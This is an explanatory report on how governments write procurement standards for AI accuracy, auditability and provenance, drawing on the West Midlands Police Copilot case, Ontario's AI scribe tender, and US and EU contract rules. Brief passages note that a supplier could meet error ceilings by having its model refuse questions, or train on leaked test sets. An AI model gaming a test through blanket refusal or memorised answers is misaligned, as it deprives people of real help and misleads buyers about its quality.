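# Public procurement standards and the reliability of AI used by governments

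## How governments buy AI and what reliable means

Public procurement is the purchase of goods and services by governments from outside suppliers. Governments get most of their artificial intelligence (AI) this way, and procurement rules increasingly specify how accurate, open to inspection and traceable it must be. A procurement standard is a requirement that a supplier must meet to win a public contract, keep it or be paid under it.

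Much of the recent rule-making concerns large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that are trained on large amounts of text and answer prompts in natural language. Chatbots such as Microsoft Copilot run on them. An LLM can give a fluent, specific answer that is wrong. A false output here means a statement that does not match the facts, or the document or recording the system was supposed to follow. If the system made up the content, the false output is usually called a hallucination.

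### The West Midlands Police case

On 6 November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no away supporters in the ground. A safety advisory group, the panel that advises the city council on licensing such events, had decided on 16 October to keep them out, as West Midlands Police had recommended. After public criticism the group arranged to reconsider the decision on 24 October, and the police wrote a report for that meeting. The report listed Maccabi's most recent UK match as a game against West Ham United on 9 November 2023.

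There was no such match. In a letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary traced the statement to a Microsoft Copilot search (Cooke, 2026). Someone from the force had described it to the inspectors as "an AI hallucination".

The invented match cannot have caused the original ban, because it first appeared in writing eight days later. Other AI-derived claims may have contributed to it. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a police letter sent on 10 October, before the decision, contained questionable claims about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam, some gathered through an AI search. Cooke found that the police did not repeat the letter's errors aloud at the 16 October meeting, but thought the commanders would have had them in mind. Cooke's main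 explanation was confirmation bias, which would mean that Copilot supplied bad material to people already inclined to believe it.

The force then gave three different explanations of where the match had come from. On 1 December its chief constable told MPs that the source was "social media scraping" and denied that the force had used an AI search. On 6 January 2026 the force said that the match came from a Google search and that it did "not use AI". Six days later the chief constable wrote that the source had been Copilot. The force later suspended the tool "until further notice", according to The JC, a Jewish newspaper in London. In August 2026 the IOPC, which investigates police conduct, announced an investigation into the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member. The staff member is alleged to have taken inaccurate information from AI searches and to have done nothing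 to keep it out of the briefings.

It is not certain that the force had bought the tool used for this search. According to minutes from September 2025, which The JC also reported, the force already had a written policy on Copilot and was reserving access for office staff because of the cost. That suggests the force had paid licences, but it does not prove that the search ran on one, and the Home Affairs Committee saw evidence that the use was unauthorised.

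### Three things a contract can ask for

Epistemic reliability is the degree to which people are justified in relying on what a system tells them. Reliance is justified if the system is usually right, indicates when it may be wrong, and gives answers that people can check. Governments pursue this in contracts mostly through requirements for accuracy, auditability and provenance.

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct on a defined task, measured against a defined reference. We can infer almost nothing about Copilot's accuracy from the West Ham match, since nobody counted how many football fixtures it got right. A tool that was correct 99 times in 100 would score well and could still have produced the sentence about the match, so an accuracy figure gives limited assurance about any single answer. It would help if the tool flagged its lowest-confidence answers. Calibration is how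 closely a system's stated confidence corresponds to how often it is right, and contracts tend to handle it through clauses on truthfulness and uncertainty.

Auditability is the degree to which someone other than the developer can establish what a system did and how well it works. Anyone who had checked a retained log of the query and the answer could have found out on 1 December what the force did not tell Parliament until 12 January.

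Provenance is the recorded origin of an answer, a piece of content, or a system and its data. If the police report had labelled the fixture as coming from a Copilot search, or linked it to a fixture list, any member of the safety group could have checked it quickly.

Even when a contract makes an AI system's answers checkable, someone still has to check them. The Home Affairs Committee blamed the force for skipping even basic due diligence, and Cooke found that some of the report's material had never gone through the force's own intelligence unit.

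### The steps of a purchase

Ontario offers a clearer example of how a government buys AI. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, set out to approve a list of AI scribes that doctors and hospitals could then buy. AI scribes listen to a medical appointment and write the clinical note. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes in detail how the approval process went.

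A government buyer first decides what problem it needs to solve and whether to use AI to solve it. At this stage, a reliability requirement limits the use of AI. In Ontario, for instance, a steering committee will endorse a ministry's proposed AI project only after the ministry completes a workbook showing that the project meets the province's principles, one of which is that systems be "reliable and valid".

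The buyer next writes a specification, which states what the product must do. It may define "accurate" by naming a task, a reference to compare the output against and a threshold, or it may leave the word undefined. The buyer also chooses whether each requirement is mandatory or scored. Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*, the agency's page on the scribe purchase, lists both kinds. A bidder who misses a mandatory requirement is disqualified, while one who does badly on a scored requirement can make up the points elsewhere.

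The solicitation, or published invitation to bid, is the natural place to demand test results and documents. In its first round, Ontario asked vendors to attest that their own scribes met certain requirements, such as producing comprehensive notes. Eleven of the 20 vendors eventually approved never supplied an independent security audit or certificate.

The buyer then evaluates the bids. Supply Ontario sensibly gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings and had medical professionals judge the resulting notes, but its scoring gave accuracy little weight. Accuracy was worth 20 of 530 points, or 4%, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159. Vendors needed 371 points overall to pass, with no minimum for any single criterion. A vendor could therefore score zero on accuracy, security and bias controls, losing 93 points in total, and still pass with 437.

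The evaluators found that nine of the 20 approved scribes made things up, such as a statement that there were "no masses found" when nobody in the recording had discussed masses. Twelve wrote down a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that all this happened during testing and not in real appointments, according to HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. The audit did not document harm to patients, but his reply is a weak defence of the purchase because all 20 vendors won approval with those errors on file.

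An acceptance test checks whether the delivered system meets the thresholds in the specification when run on the buyer's own material. The buyer runs it after the award and before paying for the system or starting to use it. Ontario's only test came earlier, and it relied on notes that vendors produced offline and submitted. Vendors signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but the Auditor General of Ontario noted that a vendor could have run the recordings several times or altered the result. A test on the installed product would have prevented both.

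Monitoring matters more for AI than for most software, because a developer can change a product's model without users seeing any difference. The contract can require repeat tests, logs, notice of model changes, and a way for staff to report errors. Ontario's government had not yet decided who would track its AI projects after endorsement, or on what schedule.

The last stage is renewal or termination, when the buyer can add new terms or, if the contract allows it, leave. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo to US federal agencies known as M-26-04, says that agencies should, where practicable, add its requirements to existing LLM contracts before exercising any option to extend them.

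Buyers can add a reliability requirement at any of these steps, but it is less useful if they add it late. If the specification sets no threshold, evaluators cannot reject a bidder for missing it, acceptance testers have no standard to measure against, and a buyer who wants to terminate for poor accuracy will have trouble identifying which term the supplier breached.

Many buyers don't go through all the steps themselves. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates deals that the whole US government can use. In October, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that one of these deals gives agencies 40% off metered use of Anthropic's Claude models with no minimum purchase. An agency ordering under such a deal accepts most of the existing terms, so any reliability requirement must already be in GSA's contract or be included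 in the agency's own order.

### Who each kind of rule binds

Direct regulation binds whoever the law names, including companies that never sell to the state. The EU AI Act, for example, places duties on developers and users of AI systems. Some AI laws are narrower. Ontario's Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, in force since January 2025, lets the province make rules for AI in public bodies but has little effect until the province does so.

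Executive Order 14319, which the US President issued to the executive branch on 23 July 2025, set out principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality for the LLMs that federal agencies buy. It also directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to issue guidance. OMB did so in memo M-26-04, which binds agencies and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

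A contract clause binds the parties that sign the contract. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an early draft of what is now clause GSAR 552.239-7001 (the GSA clause), contains instructions first for the agency and then for the supplier. The contracting officer, a government employee, "must insert the clause" in contracts for AI, and the clause itself is addressed to the contractor.

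GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, a standing departure from its own regulations. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers could use it before its effective date and can choose to add it to existing contracts.

Voluntary model clauses are ready-made contract text that becomes binding only when a buyer copies it into a contract. A guideline, such as Ontario's AI Playbook, is advice. The Playbook explains to ministries how to comply with the province's AI Directive, which is binding on them.

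| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memo M-25-21 (agencies' use of AI) | 3 April 2025 | Binds US federal agencies | M-26-04 built on it in December 2025 |
| OMB memo M-25-22 (buying AI) | 3 April 2025 | Binds US federal agencies | M-26-04 complements it |
| OMB memo M-26-04 (LLMs) | 11 December 2025 | Binds US federal agencies, except for national security systems | Lapses after two years unless OMB decides otherwise |
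| GSA clause | Effective 19 October 2026 | Binds suppliers whose contracts contain it | Class deviation; formal rulemaking to follow |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Law; binds developers and users of AI | In force since August 2024; duties apply in stages |
| EU model clauses | Updated March 2025 | None until a buyer adopts them | Available to public buyers |
| Ontario AI Directive | Part of a framework published in September 2023 | Binds ministries and provincial agencies | In force at the time of the 2026 audit |

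Vought's memo M-26-04 sets a procurement standard and excludes anything agencies do as regulators of other people's AI. Unlike a law, which developers must follow to stay in the market, a procurement standard lets them decline the government's business and keep selling to everyone else. Buyers can also use regulators' requirements in their own standards. In April 2025, England's health service told hospitals to use only AI scribes registered as medical devices with the medicines regulator.

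### How a rule for agencies reaches a developer

These memos give OMB no authority over AI companies, but OMB can tell agencies what to demand, and agencies can put those demands in contracts. But the contractor is often not the developer, because agencies commonly buy LLMs through resellers or as one component of a larger software product. What an agency can then find out, or get changed, "will depend on the willingness of the actual AI developer to collaborate", as Vought put it. The memo advises agencies to allow for this when they apply its requirements, which is realistic but also a considerable concession.

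The GSA clause is meant to reach further down the supply chain. The main contractor must pass its terms on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM processing government data, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). But a firm counts as a subcontractor only if it handles government data. The clause therefore plainly covers a developer that runs the model on its own servers, but seems not to cover one whose published model a contractor downloads and runs elsewhere, because the data never reaches that developer. The chip company Nvidia had argued for roughly this result over the summer, in a comment that Will quoted: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

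Officials also rely on some AI that these terms do not cover. The GSA clause does not normally apply when a contractor uses an LLM only on its own internal systems, so a consultant's report to an agency can contain AI-written passages that were not subject to any reliability requirement. M-26-04 does not require agencies to apply its terms to models they obtain under a free open-source licence.

Staff can also open a free chatbot in a browser. In Ontario's public service, unapproved sites accounted for 94% of staff use of generative AI sites between April and August 2025. The one approved site, Microsoft Copilot Chat, accounted for the other 6%. The Auditor General of Ontario found that staff who opened Copilot in Chrome or Firefox without logging in to their work account lost the data protection that the government's set-up provided.

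## Accuracy as a contract requirement

A buyer and a supplier can settle whether a product is accurate enough only if the contract specifies a task, a reference answer for each test question, a metric that turns graded answers into a number, and a tolerated error rate. The requirement "The assistant shall be 95% accurate" specifies only the error rate, so nobody can test whether a product meets it.

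An accuracy requirement should name the task, because one product can score differently on tasks that sound alike. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that the company Nava built for caseworkers in Los Angeles, who help people apply for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. On 89 questions, the chatbot scored 85% when given multiple-choice options and 76% when it had to answer in free text. If the contract does not name the task, a supplier can truthfully report the 85% to a buyer whose staff will only use free text.

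An accuracy score depends on the reference answers used for grading. Canada's AI Answers, a trial assistant, draws only on government websites (Government of Canada, 2025). While grading the assistant's answers, the employment department discovered that its own pages gave outdated instructions for submitting forms. An assistant that repeated those instructions would match the website but misinform the person asking. The same problem could arise with America.gov, a chatbot that the White House launched on 29 September 2026 with a promise of "simple answers only from official government sources", according to *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026). Official guidance is a reasonable reference for a contract, since a supplier can't be responsible for the government's mistakes, but a good score then shows only that the assistant reports the guidance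 faithfully.

The choice of metric can change the result by more than ten percentage points. In its second trial, AI Answers had an accuracy of 95%, but evaluators rated only 80.5% of its answers "golden", meaning fully correct and useful.

If the tolerated error rate is missing, evaluators cannot reject a bidder for inaccuracy alone, as in Ontario's purchase of AI scribes.

### Robustness, consistency and benchmark scores

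Robustness is how well a system keeps working when something goes wrong, such as a garbled question or a failed connection to its document store. Consistency is whether it gives materially the same answer when people repeat or reword a question. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored consistency separately from factuality, which is whether the claims in an answer are accurate. A chatbot can be consistent and always wrong. It can also be right nine days out of ten, which looks good as an average, but two people with identical circumstances may then get opposite advice, and a test that asks each question once cannot detect this.

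A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* covers SNAP, and Claude Opus 5 ranked first on it on 12 October 2026, with 76.93%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 74.90%, although it cost nearly twice as much to run on the test. Such a ranking helps a buyer draw up a shortlist and shows that a more expensive model is not always more accurate. But it does not measure the whole system the buyer will receive, which combines a model with instructions, a collection of documents and filters. The British government raised the accuracy of its own assistant, GOV.UK Chat, from 76% to 90%, and credited both newer models and the work of its data scientists (Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026)).

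### What the legal texts require

Article 15 of the AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The supplier must declare the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use. The Act also sets requirements for high-risk systems on records, documentation and oversight. Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by Annex I.

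Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical threshold for accuracy. The Act's preamble (*Recital 74*, European Commission) ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". This is sensible for a law that covers many kinds of product, but it gives buyers little to enforce until the missing European standards provide more detail. The duty to declare accuracy is more useful, because buyers can copy the supplier's published metric and level into the contract and test the system against them. However, the supplier chooses the metric and will naturally prefer a flattering one.

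The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) put the same duty into contract text. Article 8 requires the supplier to deliver an appropriate level of accuracy and refers to Annex G for the levels and metrics. Another clause requires testing before delivery against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and the buyer can insist that the supplier test the system in the buyer's own environment. The supplier must then keep the system compliant until the contract ends, and correct it if it falls short. Annex G consists of one line, "Describe here the required levels of accuracy", so the clauses can enforce an accuracy figure only if the parties write one in.

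In the United States, OMB memo M-25-21 requires federal agencies to test AI before they deploy it for a high-impact use. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The test must reflect expected real-world outcomes. An agency that cannot see the supplier's code, model or data must test the AI another way, such as by querying the service and observing its outputs. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following this and the memo's other minimum practices. They must stop any high-impact use that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer has waived the requirement. Limited pilots are exempt. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces these practices through a Biden-era memo to a decade of advocacy by researchers,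 companies and civil society groups.

M-25-21 sets no accuracy threshold, so a supplier whose product does badly in the agency's test breaches the contract only if the agency wrote an accuracy requirement into it.

| | AI Act, Article 15 | EU model clauses, Article 8 | OMB memo M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The system's intended purpose | The buyer describes it in Annex A | The agency's planned use |
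| Reference answers | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Metric | The supplier declares it | Annex G, blank | The agency chooses |
| Tolerated error rate | "Appropriate"; the supplier declares a level | Annex G, blank | The agency chooses |

### The argument over Annex G

In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement law scholar Sanchez-Graells called Article 8 "an empty shell" because all its substance sits in annexes that are blank or nearly blank. The 2025 update and the official commentary did not fill them in. Sanchez-Graells expects most public buyers to lack the skill to do so, and therefore to negotiate the figures with suppliers or ask bidders to propose their own. Suppliers would then be setting the rules meant to bind them. The few buyers who could write a good Annex G have little need for the template.

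The obvious defence is that a template's drafters cannot know the task. Wall makes the general point in *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* that the clauses "cannot be a one-size-fits-all solution", because a buyer must understand the use case before choosing terms. For example, an error rate that would be acceptable for a marketing tool could be dangerous in a hospital.

Wall's point is a good reason not to print a single percentage in Annex G, but the Commission could still set out the four parts of a testable requirement, which are the same for every product. It could print them as headings, with filled-in examples for common purchases. Sanchez-Graells asks for roughly this, a library of developed options for each annex.

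### A completed Annex G

Suppose a national benefits agency wants an assistant that will answer 200,000 enquiries a year from the public. An assistant that only explains the rules may well fall outside the AI Act's high-risk categories, but the agency can still use the clauses voluntarily. Its Annex G might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Answer the public's questions about eligibility, amounts, deadlines and applications for the benefits the agency pays, under the rules in force on the test date, including follow-up questions |
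| Test questions | A random draw from the past year's enquiries, with personal details removed; the supplier does not see them beforehand |
| Reference answers | Two benefits specialists each write an answer from the rules; a third settles disagreements |
| Metric | The share of answers that are wrong. An answer is wrong if it misstates a rule or omits a condition that would change what the person should do. Refusals go in a separate count |
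| Tolerated error rate | Below 3% for all errors; below 1% for serious errors, which could cost someone a payment or a deadline |
| Pass rule | All errors: the whole 95% interval for the error rate lies below 3%. Serious errors: the test shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% |

The two-specialist rule is reasonable, since Gosciak and colleagues had two experts confirm each answer in their set of 770 SNAP questions. The task entry must also include which rules apply where, because Full Fact found that several chatbots gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differed between its four nations.

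Buyers are most likely to leave out the pass rule, and without it the supplier and the agency can both claim to be right about the same test results.

### How many questions the test needs

Take the ceiling on serious errors first. Suppose the assistant's true rate of serious error is exactly 1%. Each randomly drawn question then has a 99% chance of producing no serious error, and the chance of getting through n questions without one is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times, or 0.99ⁿ. The agency wants a clean result to be unlikely, at most 5%, for a system this bad:

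0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

So the agency needs 299 questions. If the assistant answers them all without a serious error, the agency can say with 95% confidence that its serious error rate is below 1%. A test of 100 questions is too short, because a system with a 1% serious error rate would have a 37% chance of answering them all without one.

A test that allows no errors can also fail good products. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the ceiling, would fail about 78% of the time. The agency can make the test fairer by asking more questions and allowing a few errors. At the same confidence level, it can allow one error in 473 questions, two in 628 or four in 1,000.

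Now take the ceiling on all errors. The agency asks 1,000 questions and the assistant gets 30 wrong. The observed error rate is 3%, but another 1,000 questions would probably give a slightly different count. A standard way to express this is to keep every true rate p for which 30 errors would be an unsurprising result:

|0.03 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 1,000)

Solving for p gives a 95% interval from about 2.1% to 4.3%. The interval lies above 2%, so the assistant fails a 2% ceiling. Because the interval contains 3%, the test doesn't show whether the assistant meets a 3% ceiling.

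Whoever carries the burden of proof wins in that case. Under the pass rule in the example the supplier carries it, and must make no more than 19 errors in 1,000. If the contract instead obliged the agency to prove a breach, the agency would need to find at least 41. Between 20 and 40 errors the outcome depends entirely on a sentence that many contracts will not contain. (The interval guards against bad luck in both directions, while the 299-question calculation considers only whether the rate is too high. A contract should name the method it uses.)

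A larger test narrows the range only slowly. An assistant with an observed error rate of 2% needs about 1,100 questions to show that it is below the 3% ceiling, and one at 2.5% needs about 4,500. Specialists have to grade all of those answers, so a buyer who sets a ceiling close to the lowest error rate the market can deliver is also committing to an expensive test.

Even a small error rate can produce many wrong answers across an agency's workload. At 200,000 enquiries a year, a 3% error rate means 6,000 wrong answers, or about 16 a day.

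### Errors that cost more than others

A single error rate counts giving someone the wrong opening time, which wastes an afternoon, the same as wrongly telling them they can't claim a benefit, which may cost them months of income. A contract could instead weight errors by the harm they cause, so that a serious error counts as, say, ten minor ones. This produces a single score, but it lets a supplier make up for serious errors by fixing minor ones. Separate ceilings for serious and minor errors, as in the example, prevent that.

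Refusals need to be counted separately from errors, because a supplier could meet almost any error ceiling by having its model decline to answer. The benefits technology company Propel pointed out that a model graded strictly on accuracy might refuse all eligibility questions, since users never supply every relevant fact.

The harm an error does also depends on who reads the answer. Gosciak and colleagues gave 125 caseworkers 45 difficult SNAP questions each. One group worked without a chatbot and got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot suggestion with each question, and the researchers set the share of correct suggestions in advance, at ten levels from 53% to 100%. Caseworkers scored 73% when the chatbot was 80–93% accurate. They scored only 76% when it was 96–100% accurate, because they often disregarded correct suggestions.

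For an assistant that only staff will use, then, paying for the last few points of accuracy may bring little benefit. But wrong suggestions lowered caseworkers' accuracy by 18 percentage points on average, and from 75% to about 30% on easy questions. The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones, as the correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. A buyer could reasonably respond with a stricter limit on errors for common, easy questions, which staff would mostly have answered correctly without help. The study used multiple-choice questions and suggestions selected by experts, so results could well be worse in an office, where staff write their own prompts.

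### Unrepresentative and leaked questions

All the calculations above assume that the test questions are a random sample of what the public will ask. If they are not, the interval can still be calculated but means little. In Canada's third trial, follow-up questions were 2% more likely to produce errors than other questions, so a test made up only of opening questions would overstate the product's accuracy. Rare questions are another risk. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, compared general chatbots' answers with official sources and found quality especially uneven on specialised or less common queries.

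Near-duplicate questions cause a less visible problem, because 100 questions in ten wordings each carry much less information than 1,000 separate questions. The true interval is then wider than the formula gives. In a report for NIST, the US standards agency, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) describe statistical models that estimate how difficult each question is and how much each source of variation adds to a score's uncertainty. They tried the approach on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks. A benefits agency probably doesn't need the full method, but whoever designs its test should know why the simple formula can understate the uncertainty.

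If a test set leaks, a supplier can train a model on the questions and score well without the model being any better at the job. M-25-21 advises agencies to check for this. It also allows an agency without access to a model to give its evaluation data to the vendor and receive the results, which can easily leak the test. An agency that can query the service should preferably run the tests itself, and should secure the right to do so in the contract.

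In August 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on sealed data, which their developers have not seen (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). The programme begins with image analysis, so for now a benefits agency has to keep its own sealed test set. It also has to write new questions for each retest and limit the number of attempts. If an inadequate system has a 5% chance of passing by luck, its chance of passing at least once in five attempts is about 23%, even with new questions each time.

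### How accurate government assistants have been

The Government Digital Service published one of the larger accuracy evaluations in March 2026. In the first pilot, 10,136 people put 23,838 questions to a web version of GOV.UK Chat. In the second, 641 people put 2,670 questions to a version in the government's app over four weeks. The team reviewed the answers to 1,338 of the questions within the assistant's scope. Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers. The latest figure was 90% accuracy across all topics.

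Graders counted an answer as accurate only if it met every standard that applies to published government guidance. Many of the 10% of answers graded inaccurate dealt with only part of a question, so the share of users who read something false may be below 10%. However, GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of in-scope questions. If the accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions received an accurate answer.

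Canada ran three public trials of AI Answers between June 2025 and January 2026. The intervals in this table use the formula above and assume that the graded answers were a random sample.

| AI Answers trial | Questions asked | Answers graded | Accuracy | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | 1,763 | 800 | 94% | 4.6–7.9% |
| October–November 2025 | 2,866 | 994 | 95% | 3.8–6.5% |
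| December 2025–January 2026 | 3,222 | 1,155 | 96.7% | 2.4–4.5% |

These are good results, but the data behind them are somewhat untidy. The Government of Canada gives the size of the first sample as 800 questions in one place and as 13% of the total in another. The second figure would mean about 230 questions and would widen the interval to between 3.6% and 9.9%. An AI system graded 174 of the answers in the third sample. Invitations to the trials also appeared on different web pages and so attracted different questions, which makes it hard to tell how much of the rise from 94% to 96.7% came from improvements to the assistant.

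Even the best of the three trials would not have met the 3% ceiling in the worked example, because its interval contains 3%. GOV.UK Chat would have far exceeded the ceiling under its own stricter grading. A buyer who wants a 3% ceiling should run a trial before the tender, because otherwise it may receive no honest bids.

Some other government agencies have had much less evidence of how accurate their AI is. Canada's tax agency spent more than $18 million from 2018–19 onwards on a chatbot called Charlie, which answered two of six questions correctly when the federal Auditor General tested it, while other public AI tools got five of six right (Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA's $18 Million 'Charlie' Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*). With only six questions, Charlie's true accuracy could have been anywhere from about 10% to 70%. The agency has since moved Charlie to generative AI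 and reported about 90% accuracy in tests before release.

*Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA), found that the US tax agency, the IRS, had not assessed the accuracy of the chat tools in its collections service and had no performance measures for them. The tools included a chatbot with preprogrammed answers, in use since December 2021, and live chat with staff, which the agency made permanent in June 2025. The auditors identified 29 chatbot responses that gave too little information and 44 keywords or questions that the bot failed to recognise or answer adequately. The usage data was also unreliable. One record showed a single employee handling 603 chats at once in a system that allows three. An accuracy clause would have been difficult to enforce because the agency could not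 have produced trustworthy numbers about its own service.

### NIST's guidance on evaluation

NIST published several documents in 2026 that a buyer could use when writing a test. One, a draft called AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models and was open for comment until 31 March. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of the draft, says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

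A second draft, AI 200-2, followed in August and is closer to what Annex G needs. According to ANSI (2026), the American standards body, it sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build assessments from their own objectives instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. NIST (2026) invited comments from anyone interested, including procurement specialists. The guidance is voluntary and deals with method, so an agency that follows it will still have to decide how many wrong answers it will accept.

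## Truthfulness, uncertainty and political neutrality

US federal rules for LLMs cover accuracy, how a system should respond when the answer is unclear, and whether its answers may favour a political side. Executive Order 14319 introduced the two principles behind these requirements in July 2025, and OMB memo M-26-04 repeated them that December.

The "truth-seeking" principle requires LLMs to "be truthful" when a user asks for facts or analysis, to put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The "ideological neutrality" principle requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into the outputs unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. The order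 gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its one example of a dogma, in a passage reproduced in the law firm Akin's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI*. Vought left the example out of M-26-04.

The order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Trump, 2025) treats political bias as a cause of error, on the grounds that ideological biases in a model "can distort the quality and accuracy of the output". Such biases do sometimes cause errors. In February 2024, for example, Google's Gemini generated historically inaccurate pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War, which many critics took as political. But political bias and error can also occur separately, so a buyer needs a different test for each.

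### Four demands in two principles

The two principles contain four separate demands, and a system can meet any one of them while failing another.

| Demand | A case that meets it | What the same case fails |
|---|---|---|
| Be correct | An assistant guesses a claimant's deadline and happens to be right | It asserted something it had no good basis for |
| Do not assert what the available information makes doubtful | An assistant repeats an outdated instruction from the agency's own website | The answer is incorrect |
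| Admit uncertainty | An assistant explains that economists disagree about a tax cut, then cites only studies that one party likes | The answer favours a political side |
| Do not favour a political side | An assistant gives supporters of both parties the same invented unemployment figure | It admits no uncertainty, and the figure is wrong |

The distinction between the first two demands comes mainly from *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt, Finnveden and colleagues, 2021), where a system is truthful if it avoids stating falsehoods and honest if it states only what it believes. Honesty is difficult to test because nobody can reliably establish what a model believes, or whether it believes anything. Requiring every statement to be true is too strict, since even a careful source is sometimes wrong. Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements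 that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this.

Copilot's invented football match between West Ham and Maccabi Tel Aviv would probably count as negligent, because checking any fixture list would have exposed the error. The outdated instruction in the table would not count as negligent, because the assistant had no better source.

The order's requirement that LLMs "shall be truthful" makes no exception for understandable errors. Read literally, it prohibits every false statement, and no LLM on the market could comply.

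M-26-04 recognises that the two principles matter to different degrees in different products. In a footnote, Vought observes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. The same could be said of most of what agencies buy, such as systems that code invoices or transcribe medical appointments, because these can make many errors but rarely deal with anything political.

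### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA had to turn the principles into contract terms that a supplier could sign, and over seven months it twice changed how strict they were.

GSA's March 2026 draft required the contractor to "make commercial efforts" to ensure that its AI system followed both principles. The draft restored the reference to DEI and dropped the exception for partisan judgments that the user asks for or can see. Without that exception, a tool could have violated the draft's terms by playing a hostile member of Congress to help officials rehearse for a hearing, even if the agency had ordered it for that purpose.

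The second draft, published on 17 June, removed the DEI wording, as the law firm Venable (2026) noted, but was otherwise stricter. The contractor now "must ensure" that developers built and monitored the LLM in line with the principles. The neutrality paragraph also listed ways a contractor might embed partisan judgments, such as through its choice of training data or its system prompt (standing instructions a model receives before the user's question).

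The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, objected to both the truthfulness and neutrality requirements in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It said the truthfulness standard was unachievable because hallucination is a known limitation of every current LLM, so a contractor could do everything right and still be liable for the cost of removing the product. It wanted GSA to require "commercially reasonable efforts" instead. It also described "neutral, nonpartisan" as subjective and asked for testable criteria or an established evaluation framework. Finally, it argued that because neutrality depends mostly on how the developer trained the model, a firm that builds on someone else's model could configure its product perfectly and still be in breach.

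Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, similarly complained that it is "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's probabilistic system does (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

The association was right that nobody can promise a truthful LLM. However, a supplier can commit to an error rate below 3% on a defined task, and an agency can test whether the supplier meets it. The association's proposal of "commercially reasonable efforts" would release the supplier from an impossible duty without giving the buyer an achievable commitment in its place.

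GSA's final text, in force since 19 October 2026, is close to what the association requested. In the wording Will quoted, the contractor must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual questions and to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The final text no longer includes the ban on embedding partisan judgments.

| Text | Strength of the duty | Truth | Uncertainty | Neutrality |
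|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319, July 2025 | Agencies may buy only LLMs that follow the principles | "Truthful" | Must acknowledge it | Required; names DEI |
| M-26-04, December 2025 | Agencies must put compliance terms in LLM contracts | "Truthful" | Must acknowledge it | Required; no mention of DEI |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | "Commercial efforts" | "Truthful" | Must acknowledge it | Required; names DEI |
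| GSA draft, June 2026 | "Must ensure" | "Truthful" | Must acknowledge it | Required; no mention of DEI |
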